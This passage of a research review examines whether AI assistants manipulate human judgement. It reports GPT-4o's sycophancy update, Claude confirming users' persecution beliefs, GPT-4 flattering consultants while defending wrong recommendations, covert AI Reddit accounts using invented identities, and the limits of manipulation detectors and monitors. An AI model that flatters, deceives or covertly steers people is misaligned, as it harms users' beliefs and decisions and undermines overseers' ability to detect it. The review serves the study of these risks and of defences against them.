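In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

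The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the average number of claims predicted almost all of the variation in persuasiveness. This agrees with Hackenburg's earlier study of political persuasion.

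A large effect like this doesn't show that the AI bypassed people's reasoning, because good reasoners should also change their minds more when they hear more evidence. Suppose someone thinks a policy has a 40 per cent chance of working, then hears independent facts that are each twice as likely to be true if the policy would work as if it wouldn't. One such fact should raise their estimate to 57 per cent, and three should raise it to 84 per cent. An observer who saw only the size of the change couldn't tell this person from someone who was merely impressed by the number of facts.

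The person should change their view much less if the speaker would have found three favourable facts whatever the truth was, as a skilled advocate usually can. It is hard to say whether people in the experiment allowed enough for this, because policy questions have no agreed right answer to compare their final views with. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their data fit several explanations. Each claim might add a little weight, more claims might give people a better chance of hearing the one argument that matters to them, or people might treat the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. Only the last explanation clearly involves non-rational persuasion.

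Some of the results suggest that people couldn't tell good information from bad during the conversation. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with a feeling of having learned a lot, and about as strongly associated with persuasion. But a person can still reason carefully from a false claim they had no time to check.

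A follow-up in September 2026 gives some evidence against the idea that the AI's long, fast messages stopped people from thinking. In the elaboration likelihood model, attitudes people form without much scrutiny should fade faster, so if the idea were right, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders'. It did not fade faster among people who answered again five to ten months later, when the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. This is a weak test because the remaining effects are so small and uncertain. The results also show that one impressive conversation usually doesn't change someone's politics for long, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

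Questions with known answers test judgement more directly. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments on whether true claims persuade better than false ones, as they should if people can detect faulty reasoning. True claims had an advantage only when people were already confident in their views, and in one experiment the advantage was smaller for language models than for human persuaders. The paper points out that people tend to ask an AI about things they are unsure of, which is when truth seems to help least. It also notes that confident people may know more about the subject.

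### Suspecting an AI

Maynard argues that people relax because an assistant seems neutral. If so, reminding them that they are dealing with an AI might make them more careful. de Wynter and Yuan (2026), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, studied informal debates between people and language models. The models argued coherently and changed the beliefs of both the people debating and the audience. When people knew or suspected that an AI was involved, they were more critical of the arguments.

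Suspicion may partly result from criticism, since someone who finds an argument hollow may start to wonder whether a machine wrote it. Suspicion might also make people more critical without making them better judges, or in Kubsch's terms, raise their criterion without improving their sensitivity. For example, a manager who distrusts the assistant might reject the checkable answer along with the smooth one.

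People can also criticise an argument and still be persuaded by it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. They did not tell their own participants whether the partner was an AI or ask them to guess. In the Princeton experiment, everyone in the chat groups knew they were talking to a chatbot. Some had also read a warning that it would promote certain books, and more than half of them chose a sponsored book.

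de Wynter and Yuan found a weakness in the models too. The same models that debated persuasively could not show that they understood deeper features of the debates, such as how good an argument was or whether it had supporting premises. A listener who takes fluent argument as a sign that the speaker has thought the matter through would be wrong about these models.

### What each study measured

Few of these studies measured all three outcomes directly. In the table, "yes" means that the researchers measured the outcome and found it.

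| Study | Beliefs or choices moved | Judgement got worse | Influence went unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danry and colleagues | Yes | Yes, compared with known facts | Not measured |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Yes, confidence in answers | Yes, confidence rose without accuracy | Not measured |
| Sabour and colleagues | Yes, in hypothetical decisions | Yes, compared with a best option | Not asked, though some people volunteered suspicions |
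| Tang and colleagues | Self-reports only | Not measured | Yes, many saw products without recognising advertising |
| Salvi and colleagues | Yes, in choices of books | Not measured directly | Yes, most people reported no bias |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Yes, in attitudes and donations | Unclear, as the policies had no right answer | Not measured, though people failed to spot inaccurate claims |
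| de Wynter and Yuan | Yes, for debaters and audiences | Scrutiny of arguments, not accuracy | Suspicion of AI, not of its influence |

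## Evidence from everyday use

The people in those experiments had agreed to take part and discussed topics that researchers chose. In everyday use, people pick their own topics, and usually nobody has the right answers to check their resulting beliefs against. AI companies hold most of the records of these conversations, so much of the evidence comes from the companies' own reports.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

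On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* called its replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

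OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

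Some made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores the checkable sales answer one point above the flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points above the checkable one. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, training favours flattery when

2w > 1 − w,

or when w is above a third. At a weight of 0.3 training still favours the checkable answer, and at 0.4 it favours the flattering one, although neither signal has changed its opinion of either answer.

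Before the release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with other people's. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the company had no pre-release test for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' doubts and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

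The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because one of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used for the new reward signal. A model trained to get more thumbs up should do well on that measure whether or not its answers have improved.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed. The episode is good evidence that training partly on ratings can make a widely used model more sycophantic, and that good ratings can help get such a model released. But OpenAI didn't measure how the flattery affected people's beliefs or decisions, so we can infer little about how many people the model misled. The flattery was easy to see, and OpenAI spotted the problem within days, partly from user feedback. A model that had become slightly better at hinting might have stayed in use for much longer.

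### Distorted beliefs in conversations with Claude

A much larger set of real conversations comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They studied "situational disempowerment", which they define as having inaccurate beliefs about reality, making value judgements that aren't authentically one's own, or acting against one's own values.

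A transcript rarely shows a user's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these harms. They also looked for signs that a harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

| Type of distortion | Example of severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The assistant confirms a delusion or gives fabricated information | 0.048% |
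| Value judgements | The user systematically hands moral judgements to the assistant | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 0.018% |

Reading 1.5 million private conversations would have been slow as well as intrusive, so the researchers had language models do it:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, screened out conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical work, and ones in which the user had malicious aims.
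2. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the remaining conversations for each type of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe.
3. It checked the moderate and severe ones for signs of actual harm.
4. It wrote summaries, which software grouped by similarity, so that the researchers could read descriptions of common patterns without seeing anyone's messages.

Severe cases were rare. The most common type, severe potential to distort beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Even at that rate, Sharma and colleagues calculate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use.

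This happened most often when Claude validated what the user already believed, and next most often when it gave precise answers about things nobody could know. Outright fabrication was rare. In one group of severe cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were persecuting them, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, using words like "CONFIRMED". The users then built on each confirmation. Across the moderate and severe cases, the most common subject was what another person thought or felt, which Claude had no way to check.

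Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than the baseline rate, and this was true of all three types. The comparison can't show that the distortion caused the higher ratings, because people may rate a conversation about their marriage more highly than one about a spreadsheet, whatever the assistant writes.

Some people who acted on Claude's replies had sent messages it drafted to partners, relatives or people they were dating, and they often regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others had adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator, and most of them still believed it. Asking users to rate an answer again a month later might therefore catch the messages people regret, but it would miss many of the false beliefs, because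 someone who still believes a conspiracy theory has no reason to lower the rating.

Training on better-chosen preferences may not fully solve this. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model explicitly trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On artificial prompts, it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more potential for distortion.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around then, but the researchers don't attribute the rise to these models. Different people may have started giving feedback, or people may have begun to trust AI with more personal questions.

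### What automated classification can miss

These rates depend on Claude's ratings of people's conversations with Claude. Sharma and colleagues found that over 95 per cent of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one severity level of human ratings. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

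Accuracy matters more when the thing being counted is rare. Even if the classifier wrongly rated only 1 harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, it would produce false alarms in about 0.05 per cent of conversations, roughly two-thirds of the 0.076 per cent that the study reports. Missing severe conversations would have the opposite effect, making the true rate higher than the reported one. The screening step kept almost 90 per cent of relevant conversations, so it lost more than one in ten before Opus 4.5 could rate them.

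A classifier that is given only the conversation also has trouble judging what is true. Someone who says a colleague is stalking them may be right. A plausible invented figure can look real, which might partly explain why the study found so little fabrication. The classifier would probably miss the hint about Dana, as would a rater who hasn't opened the sales folder.

The classifier was meant to find users who treated Claude as an authority over them, but it also mistakenly flagged users who had told Claude to call *them* "Master".

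The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because they include only people who revealed the harm in the same conversation. Someone who sends a bad message to an ex-partner may never tell the chatbot about it.

### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

A manager who doubts an AI assistant's answer may ask it whether it is sure. Kate Kellogg, a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management, and her colleagues studied what happened when consultants at Boston Consulting Group did this with GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports that the study included 244 consultants. *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* (Walsh) describes 72 who tried to validate GPT-4's answers, apparently a subset of the 244.

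The consultants had to analyse a fictional company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in GPT-4's replies. When a consultant questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 typically added statistics and other information to support it. If the consultant kept pushing, GPT-4 apologised, flattered them and promised to be more transparent, but kept its conclusion. When challenged further, it used a wider mixture of logical arguments, claims to credibility and attempts to build rapport. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

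GPT-4 could flatter consultants while still defending the recommendation they were questioning, telling them things like "You are correct in your assessment." It also presented its errors as minor, or suggested that the consultant had failed to provide the necessary data. In ordinary sycophancy, the model would instead drop its recommendation to please the consultant.

Neither Walsh nor Stackpole mentions a comparison group. Without one, the study can show how GPT-4 replied when these professionals challenged it, but not that the challenges caused the extra persuasion, because GPT-4's replies might have become longer and warmer later in any conversation. Many consultants were also asking for clarification or justification, and giving them more statistics is a reasonable response.

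It also matters whether GPT-4's recommendation was right. An analyst who has recommended the right brand should defend it with more evidence when a colleague objects. Walsh reports that GPT-4 sometimes defended wrong suggestions, but the transcripts alone don't show how often its tactics led consultants to a worse decision. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, concludes that "The entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised", which seems much too strong.

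To test that claim, researchers could plant an error in some of the initial recommendations and leave the others correct. They could have half the consultants question the assistant and the other half check the company's figures instead, then count the wrong decisions in each group. Questioning the assistant would be a bad check if people were still just as likely to accept a wrong recommendation, and a harmful one if they became more likely to.

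The study points to a weakness in the earlier calculation of when checking is worthwhile. If an assistant produces arguments for whatever it has already written, asking it to check itself may have almost no chance of catching an error, even though the check can look worthwhile because it takes almost no effort.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Random assignment can measure influence that nobody notices, because researchers only have to compare people who were exposed to it with people who weren't. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, reports a preregistered experiment of this kind with 3,160 participants. Kalla randomly assigned them to three groups:

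- One group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally, without revealing that it was doing so.
- Another used the same chatbot without this change.
- The last group used the unchanged chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a policy question with two possible answers, these effects are equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. The open conversation's effect was about as large as the illusory truth effect.

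The smaller effect is hard to distinguish from zero. If the three groups were equal in size and Kalla didn't adjust for people's earlier answers, the margin of error would be about 0.085 standard deviations, and the true effect could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.12. Even this rough range rules out an effect near 0.36. Adjusting for earlier answers would narrow it.

The average doesn't reveal why hidden persuasion did so little. Let e be the share of people with whom the chatbot discussed the policy, and s the average shift among those people. If everyone else was unaffected, the average shift in the whole group is

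e × s.

If the policy came up with everybody, the hidden arguments had a very weak effect (s = 0.034). If it came up with only 9 or 10 per cent of people, each of them could have moved by as much as 0.36, the same as after an open conversation. Few people discuss economic policy while asking for recipes or help with a cover letter, so low exposure could well explain much of the small overall effect.

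The average effect across all participants, including those who didn't discuss politics, is the right figure for predicting how a chatbot would affect an election, because real users don't have to discuss politics either. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, since they require a conversation that chatbot users can avoid. For someone who does ask about the policy, the effect among participants who discussed it matters more.

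The comparison also slightly favours the open conversation, because it came after the eight weeks and its effect probably had less time to fade before Kalla measured attitudes. In Hackenburg's 2025 study of political persuasion, only about 36 to 42 per cent of a conversation's immediate effect remained a month later. Some of the hidden arguments may have worked temporarily, although that would matter less to an election than a lasting change.

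The experiment left several kinds of influence untested. Its chatbot argued against what people already thought, which is probably the hardest direction to move them. The GPT-4o update and the worst Claude conversations instead agreed with people and made them more certain. The participants also already had a view on the policy, whereas a manager may have no opinion of Dana until the assistant gives them one.

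Low exposure does not protect users who ask about the subject on which the system is steering them. In the Princeton book experiment, everyone was choosing a book, so the assistant could promote sponsored titles in every conversation. Salvi and colleagues found a large effect even when the assistant concealed its aim. The manager who asks why sales fell is in the same position, because the hint about Dana comes in the answer to their question.

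### Whether laboratory effects appear in the world

In experiments, conversations with AI systems have moved people's opinions by around 10 points on a 100-point scale. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if this effect carried over to ordinary life, people should have seen it by now. Every political campaign and intelligence agency can use these models, yet Tadepalli finds no evidence that they are persuading people outside studies. He treats this as a broader test of whether good results on easily scored tasks carry over to messier real-world ones.

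Simon gives reasons why they might not carry over here. He thinks that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving is only 25 to 52 per cent because, although the conversation itself is very cheap, a campaign still has to pay to reach people.

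The American midterm elections of November 2026 give some idea of how much reach matters. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, one Democratic firm sent over 3 million text messages, which led to over 35,000 AI conversations with voters, or a little over one for every hundred messages. If each voter got one message and each conversation moved a voter by 10 points, the average shift among everyone messaged would be about 0.12 points.

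AI advertising doesn't seem to have changed the result of the US midterm elections. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that campaigns spent over $187 million on close to 300 AI-generated advertisements, mostly for Republicans, and that Democrats won easily, in line with many earlier polls. Foreign governments also used AI in covert online campaigns, but these struggled to reach real voters.

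This is weak evidence about conversational persuasion, because most of that money paid for altered or invented videos, some too absurd to believe. A shift of one or two points would also be hard to detect in a landslide. The accuracy of the polls doesn't help much, because anyone AI had persuaded before the polls would have given pollsters their new opinion.

The main reply to Tadepalli and Simon is that influence people don't notice would leave few traces. CNA quotes Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, as saying that some attempts to sway the election may have gone unnoticed, and that people who were targeted have reasons to keep quiet.

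The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* describes a well-known case of AI persuading people in public without their knowledge. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. Over about four months, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", which users award to comments that change their view. Some accounts invented identities, including a survivor of sexual assault. Users reportedly noticed nothing, and moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers contacted them after collecting the data.

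The researchers reported a success rate of 17 or 18 per cent for their better versions, against about 3 per cent for human commenters. They must have counted differently, since 137 deltas for 1,783 comments is about 8 per cent. The forum is also an unusually easy place to persuade people, because they have asked for counterarguments and are paying attention, which removes both of Simon's obstacles. Still, the case shows that AI can successfully persuade people in public for months before anyone outside the project finds out.

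People may also fail to notice the influence of an assistant they use at work. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a news report in Russian, describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an advice programme at an imaginary farming cooperative. The analysts had to make four choices of method, each between two reasonable options. For each choice, the researchers tossed a coin to decide which option the assistant would favour. The assistant had to argue for that option without distorting the data, and to back down if the evidence supported the other option.

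The analysts matched the coin 86 per cent of the time, whereas they would have matched it about half the time if they had ignored the assistant. They switched from their initial preference in 60 per cent of cases when the assistant disagreed with it, compared with 6 per cent when it agreed. Afterwards, 52 per cent thought the final recommendation was more their own than the AI's, but the assistant had influenced them about as much as the others. Of all the analysts, 77 per cent used its arguments in at least one written answer, sometimes word for word, and 15 per cent acknowledged doing so.

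Readers of those analysts' reports would have seen little sign of the assistant. But both options were reasonable, so following its advice was not necessarily bad judgement, and the researchers had deliberately made its preferences stronger than normal. The assistant had less effect on the conclusion. When it recommended expanding the programme, 54 per cent of analysts agreed, and when it recommended against, 36 per cent still wanted to expand it. With only about 25 analysts on each side, that gap could easily be due to chance.

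AI could also influence opinion through many small changes, none of which looks like persuasion on its own. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Tools That Can Steer Public Opinion Fall Outside Current Regulation* describes research led by the Oxford Internet Institute in which language models rewrote people's social media posts to improve them. The models shifted the posts' positions in consistent directions, for example towards gun control and against the death penalty, even when instructed to preserve the meaning. In simulations using real network data from X and Facebook, these small changes gradually moved opinion. Because the opinions were simulated, this shows how such edits could shift public opinion, but not that they have done so.

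Hidden influence could leave no visible trace in election results, so the lack of one there doesn't rule it out. But Kalla's experiment would have detected a change in attitudes whether or not anyone noticed it. The lack of traces also isn't evidence of hidden influence by itself, because we would see the same thing if there were no influence.

### An observation that could decide it

AI companies are well placed to settle this because they already give new versions of their models to random groups of users. OpenAI did this before it released the GPT-4o update, and measured whether those users liked the model. A company could also survey users with and without the new version some weeks later, outside the chatbot. It could ask them questions that people often bring to an assistant and that have known answers, such as whether a supplement works or what a loan would cost in total. It could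 also ask what they had decided and whether they thought the assistant had influenced them.

The company would need to record who had discussed each topic. If Simon is right that reach is the main obstacle, the two groups should differ very little overall but clearly among people who had raised the topic. If they don't differ even among those people, the persuasion seen in laboratories isn't carrying over to ordinary use, as Tadepalli argues. If users of the new version believe more false things but are no more likely to report being influenced, they have failed to notice an influence that matters. Comparing only people who raised a topic is fair as long as the new version doesn't change who raises it.

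Such a study would need about 13,600 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 standard deviations at the usual significance level. That is 27,200 people in total, whereas Kalla's study had 3,160. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, so the study would have needed about 1 in 18,000 of them.

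## Tests of ways to protect human judgement

A warning can make people harder to persuade without making them better at telling true claims from false ones. Researchers can check for this by measuring discernment, the average belief rating of true claims minus that of false ones. Suppose readers rate true claims at 5 out of 7 on average and false claims at 3.5, and a warning lowers both ratings by a point. Discernment is 1.5 both before and after, so the warning has only made readers more distrustful.

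### Labels and warnings

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. In the week before it took effect, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether this kind of disclosure makes people harder to persuade. In the study, 1,500 adults in the UK talked to the same chatbot, which argued for a policy, but they were given different information about it.

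| What people learned | Average shift towards the policy, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 points |
| That the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The same, plus the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label probably made no difference because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98 to 99 per cent said so afterwards. The instructions, however, told them something new, including which position the chatbot would argue for and that it had orders to hide its aim. Labels also had no significant effect on how persuasive written messages were, according to *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), a survey experiment with 1,601 Americans.

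A less specific warning can work. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, in which chatbots mostly argued against participants' existing views. Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48 per cent, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would take made no significant difference.

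Neither experiment shows whether people became better judges. Every chatbot argued for one side, so people were right to discount its claims, and nobody got the warning before talking to a balanced assistant. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's trust in generative AI, which is some evidence against general distrust. But someone can trust AI as much as before and still reject a good argument because of a warning they just read. A better test would give the same warning to people talking to a one-sided chatbot and to people talking to an accurate, balanced one. If the warning improves judgement, it should reduce the first chatbot's influence much more than the second's.

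How well warnings work may also depend on the subject. In the Princeton book experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels together had no significant effect on how often people chose sponsored books. People usually have some view on housing policy that they can defend against a chatbot, but they may have none on which of two unfamiliar novels is better.

A more basic limit of disclosure is that someone has to know what to disclose. A vendor that has told the assistant to push price cuts can publish that instruction, although it has an obvious reason not to. If training on ratings has made the assistant more likely to hint that Dana lost the customers, there may be no instruction to publish. A general warning would still apply, but people may stop noticing it after seeing it every day for a month.

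### Teaching people what to look for

Danry and colleagues recommended lessons in spotting invalid arguments, but these would not help people catch valid arguments with false premises. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of such lessons, reported in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. They used a language model to identify persuasion strategies in 214,646 claims examined by professional fact-checkers, then sorted the strategies into 13 groups, such as appeals to authority, fear and conspiracy theories. They taught these strategies to some of the 749 American adults in their experiment, and had them practise on three claims with feedback. Some people also got a reminder that a persuasion strategy doesn't by itself make a claim false. Everyone then rated 20 claims, 13 of which were false and written by an AI.

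The lesson and reminder together raised discernment by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale, which was not statistically significant. The gain was 0.42 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) for claims on unfamiliar topics and almost zero for claims on familiar ones. Belief in true claims stayed the same, at about 5.1 out of 7, so the lesson does not seem to have made people cynical.

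Guo and colleagues had earlier tested the same materials on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which they told to answer as various American adults. Its discernment rose by 1.29 points, more than five times as much as people's did, so simulated readers can make a defence look much better than it is. The reminder also mattered for some models. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got the lesson without the reminder, it became more doubtful of true claims and its discernment fell by half.

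Inoculation is a related method in which people see weakened examples of manipulation before they encounter the real thing. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) traces it to the psychologist William McGuire, who compared it to vaccination in 1961. A 2010 meta-analysis found that inoculation also protects people against arguments it didn't cover. Researchers have since shown 90-second inoculation videos to about 5.4 million people as YouTube ads.

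The evidence on whether inoculation improves discernment is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people in which inoculation improved discernment without causing general distrust. It also cites five studies on emotional manipulation, in which inoculated people got better at recognising the technique, but got better at telling true from false only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Guo and colleagues cite a reanalysis of inoculation games that found players became more sceptical but no better at telling true from false. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) adds that the benefit can fade as people forget the lesson, and that inoculation may backfire if people distrust whoever provides it.

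Inoculation probably helps people judge headlines and social media posts a little better, but it is less likely to help with the sales answers. The smooth answer doesn't frighten anyone or cite an authority, so a manager who has learned to look for those tactics would find nothing wrong with it. The manager would also miss the hint about Dana, unless the lesson covered what a text leaves out.

### Alerts during the conversation

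Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested whether warnings about manipulation work better during a conversation than before it. Their browser tool reads a conversation as it happens and looks for five manipulative tactics, including flattery and favouring a brand. They had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with an AI that used these tactics at set points. One group had no help, two groups learned about the tactics beforehand, and two got an alert whenever the tool detected one. One group of each pair also had to write a response before continuing.

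People without help followed 71.7 per cent of the manipulative recommendations. Those who got simple alerts followed 53.7 per cent, and this was the only version with a significant effect. Learning about the tactics beforehand did not significantly help, and neither did having to respond to each alert, which may have been annoying.

The alerts worked even though people rarely reported manipulation on their own. Participants could flag any reply they found manipulative, but 80 per cent flagged none of the manipulative ones. They flagged 4 per cent of the flattering replies but followed 77 per cent of the recommendations that came with flattery. Asking users whether they noticed manipulation would therefore be a poor way to test a defence.

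Each group had only about 30 people, and the main measure was how often they followed bad recommendations. We can't tell whether the alerts would also have made people less likely to follow good ones. That depends a lot on how often the software raises false alerts.

### Classifiers and model judges

*Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) tested whether software can detect "hidden intentions", which are covert patterns in a model's answers that steer people's beliefs or actions. The paper defined ten kinds, including false claims of expertise, invented consensus, undisclosed advertising and strategic vagueness. Strategic vagueness is close to the smooth sales answer.

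Two small models generated answers to 4,000 prompts and were set up to show one of these behaviours in half the cases. The correct labels were therefore known in advance, and people who checked a sample mostly agreed with them. The behaviour was deliberately obvious, so the test should have been easier than detecting manipulation in real use.

Simple classifiers trained on examples did badly when the same behaviour appeared with a new topic, because they had mostly learned the topic. Language models acting as judges did better, especially when their instructions described the behaviour to look for.

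| Judge | False alarms, behaviour described | Missed, behaviour described | False alarms, no description | Missed, no description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 12% | 19% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 18% | 10% | 27% |
| o3 | 10% | 22% | 3% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15% | 7% | 66% | 2% |

Without a description, o3 missed more than half of the manipulative answers, while Claude Opus 4 flagged two-thirds of the harmless ones. These differences could partly reflect how readily each model flags an answer (Kubsch's "criterion") rather than how well it tells manipulative answers from harmless ones ("sensitivity"). The newer GPT-5.4 was not clearly better than GPT-4.1. Giving judges all ten descriptions at once helped them catch more manipulative answers, but usually made them flag more harmless ones too.

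Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct, because an answer that was supposed to be harmless could contain another kind of manipulation. The judges also saw only the prompt and the answer, but a judge would need the sales folder as well to catch the hint about Dana. Looking inside the model isn't a ready alternative, since the probe Wen and colleagues tried did little better than guessing.

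### Why most alarms can be false

A detector can have a low false alarm rate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Take o3's rates from the table, 3 per cent false alarms and 52 per cent missed, and suppose that 1 answer in 1,000 is manipulative. Out of 100,000 answers:

- 100 are manipulative, and the detector catches 48 of them.
- 99,900 are harmless, and the detector flags 2,997 of them.

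Only 48 of the 3,045 alarms (1.6 per cent) are correct. Someone who reviewed every alarm would read about 62 harmless answers for each manipulative one, and would never see the 52 manipulative answers that the detector missed.

In general, if π is the share of answers that are manipulative, TPR the share of those that the detector catches and FPR its false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

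precision = TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)).

The false alarm rate would have to fall from 3 per cent to about 0.05 per cent for half the alarms in this example to be correct. If 10 per cent of answers were manipulative, 64 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be correct. How rare manipulation is depends partly on how it is defined. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite DarkBench, a benchmark in which about half of the test conversations contained manipulative patterns, whereas Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 real conversations.

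Srivastav and colleagues conclude that bans on manipulative AI will be difficult to enforce with current detection methods. That seems right for judging individual answers, but a poor detector may still be useful for comparing models. Suppose an update raises the share of manipulative answers from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The detector would flag about 3.05 per cent of the old model's answers and 3.45 per cent of the new model's. With 100,000 answers from each, that difference is about five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The developer would know that something had changed, even though most of the flagged answers would not be manipulative.

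This assumes the false alarm rate stays the same. A new model that used more emotional language could cause more false alarms without being more manipulative, so people would still have to read a sample of the flagged answers.

### Predicting whether people will change their minds

Another approach is to ignore tactics and predict the effect on the reader. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for advice on everyday matters such as loneliness, investing and privacy. Some versions of the assistant had a hidden aim, either harmful or helpful. Before and after the conversation, people rated how much they agreed with a related statement, from 0 to 100.

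The researchers then ran prompts from four earlier manipulation-detection frameworks on the conversations. Only one score, a general rating of how persuasive the assistant was, was related to how far people's beliefs had moved, with a correlation of 0.14. The detectors may still have found manipulative language, but their scores were a poor guide to its effect.

Language models did better when they had to predict the belief change directly. Four models received the conversation and the person's initial rating, and their predictions correlated with the real changes at between 0.38 and 0.46. The best model, GPT-4o, had a typical error of about 20 points, compared with about 22 points for always guessing the average change. The predictions are therefore far too rough to show whether a particular person has been misled. Adding demographic details and personality scores made little difference.

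Even a perfect predictor couldn't distinguish good influence from bad, and a system that blocked answers for being influential would block the checkable sales answer first. Someone also has to choose which beliefs to check. If nobody thinks to check whether the manager now blames Dana, the predictor won't detect the hint. It could also miss flattery, because a manager who already blames the website may be so certain that the answer barely changes the belief.

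### Training detectors on manipulation made for the purpose

Some AI safety researchers want to find new manipulation techniques before a released model uses them. Their proposal works roughly like this:

1. Developers train an AI system to persuade people of both true and false claims.
2. Another system compares the conversations and lists the techniques in terms that people can understand and check.
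3. Developers train detectors to recognise these techniques, teach people about them and train released models not to use them.
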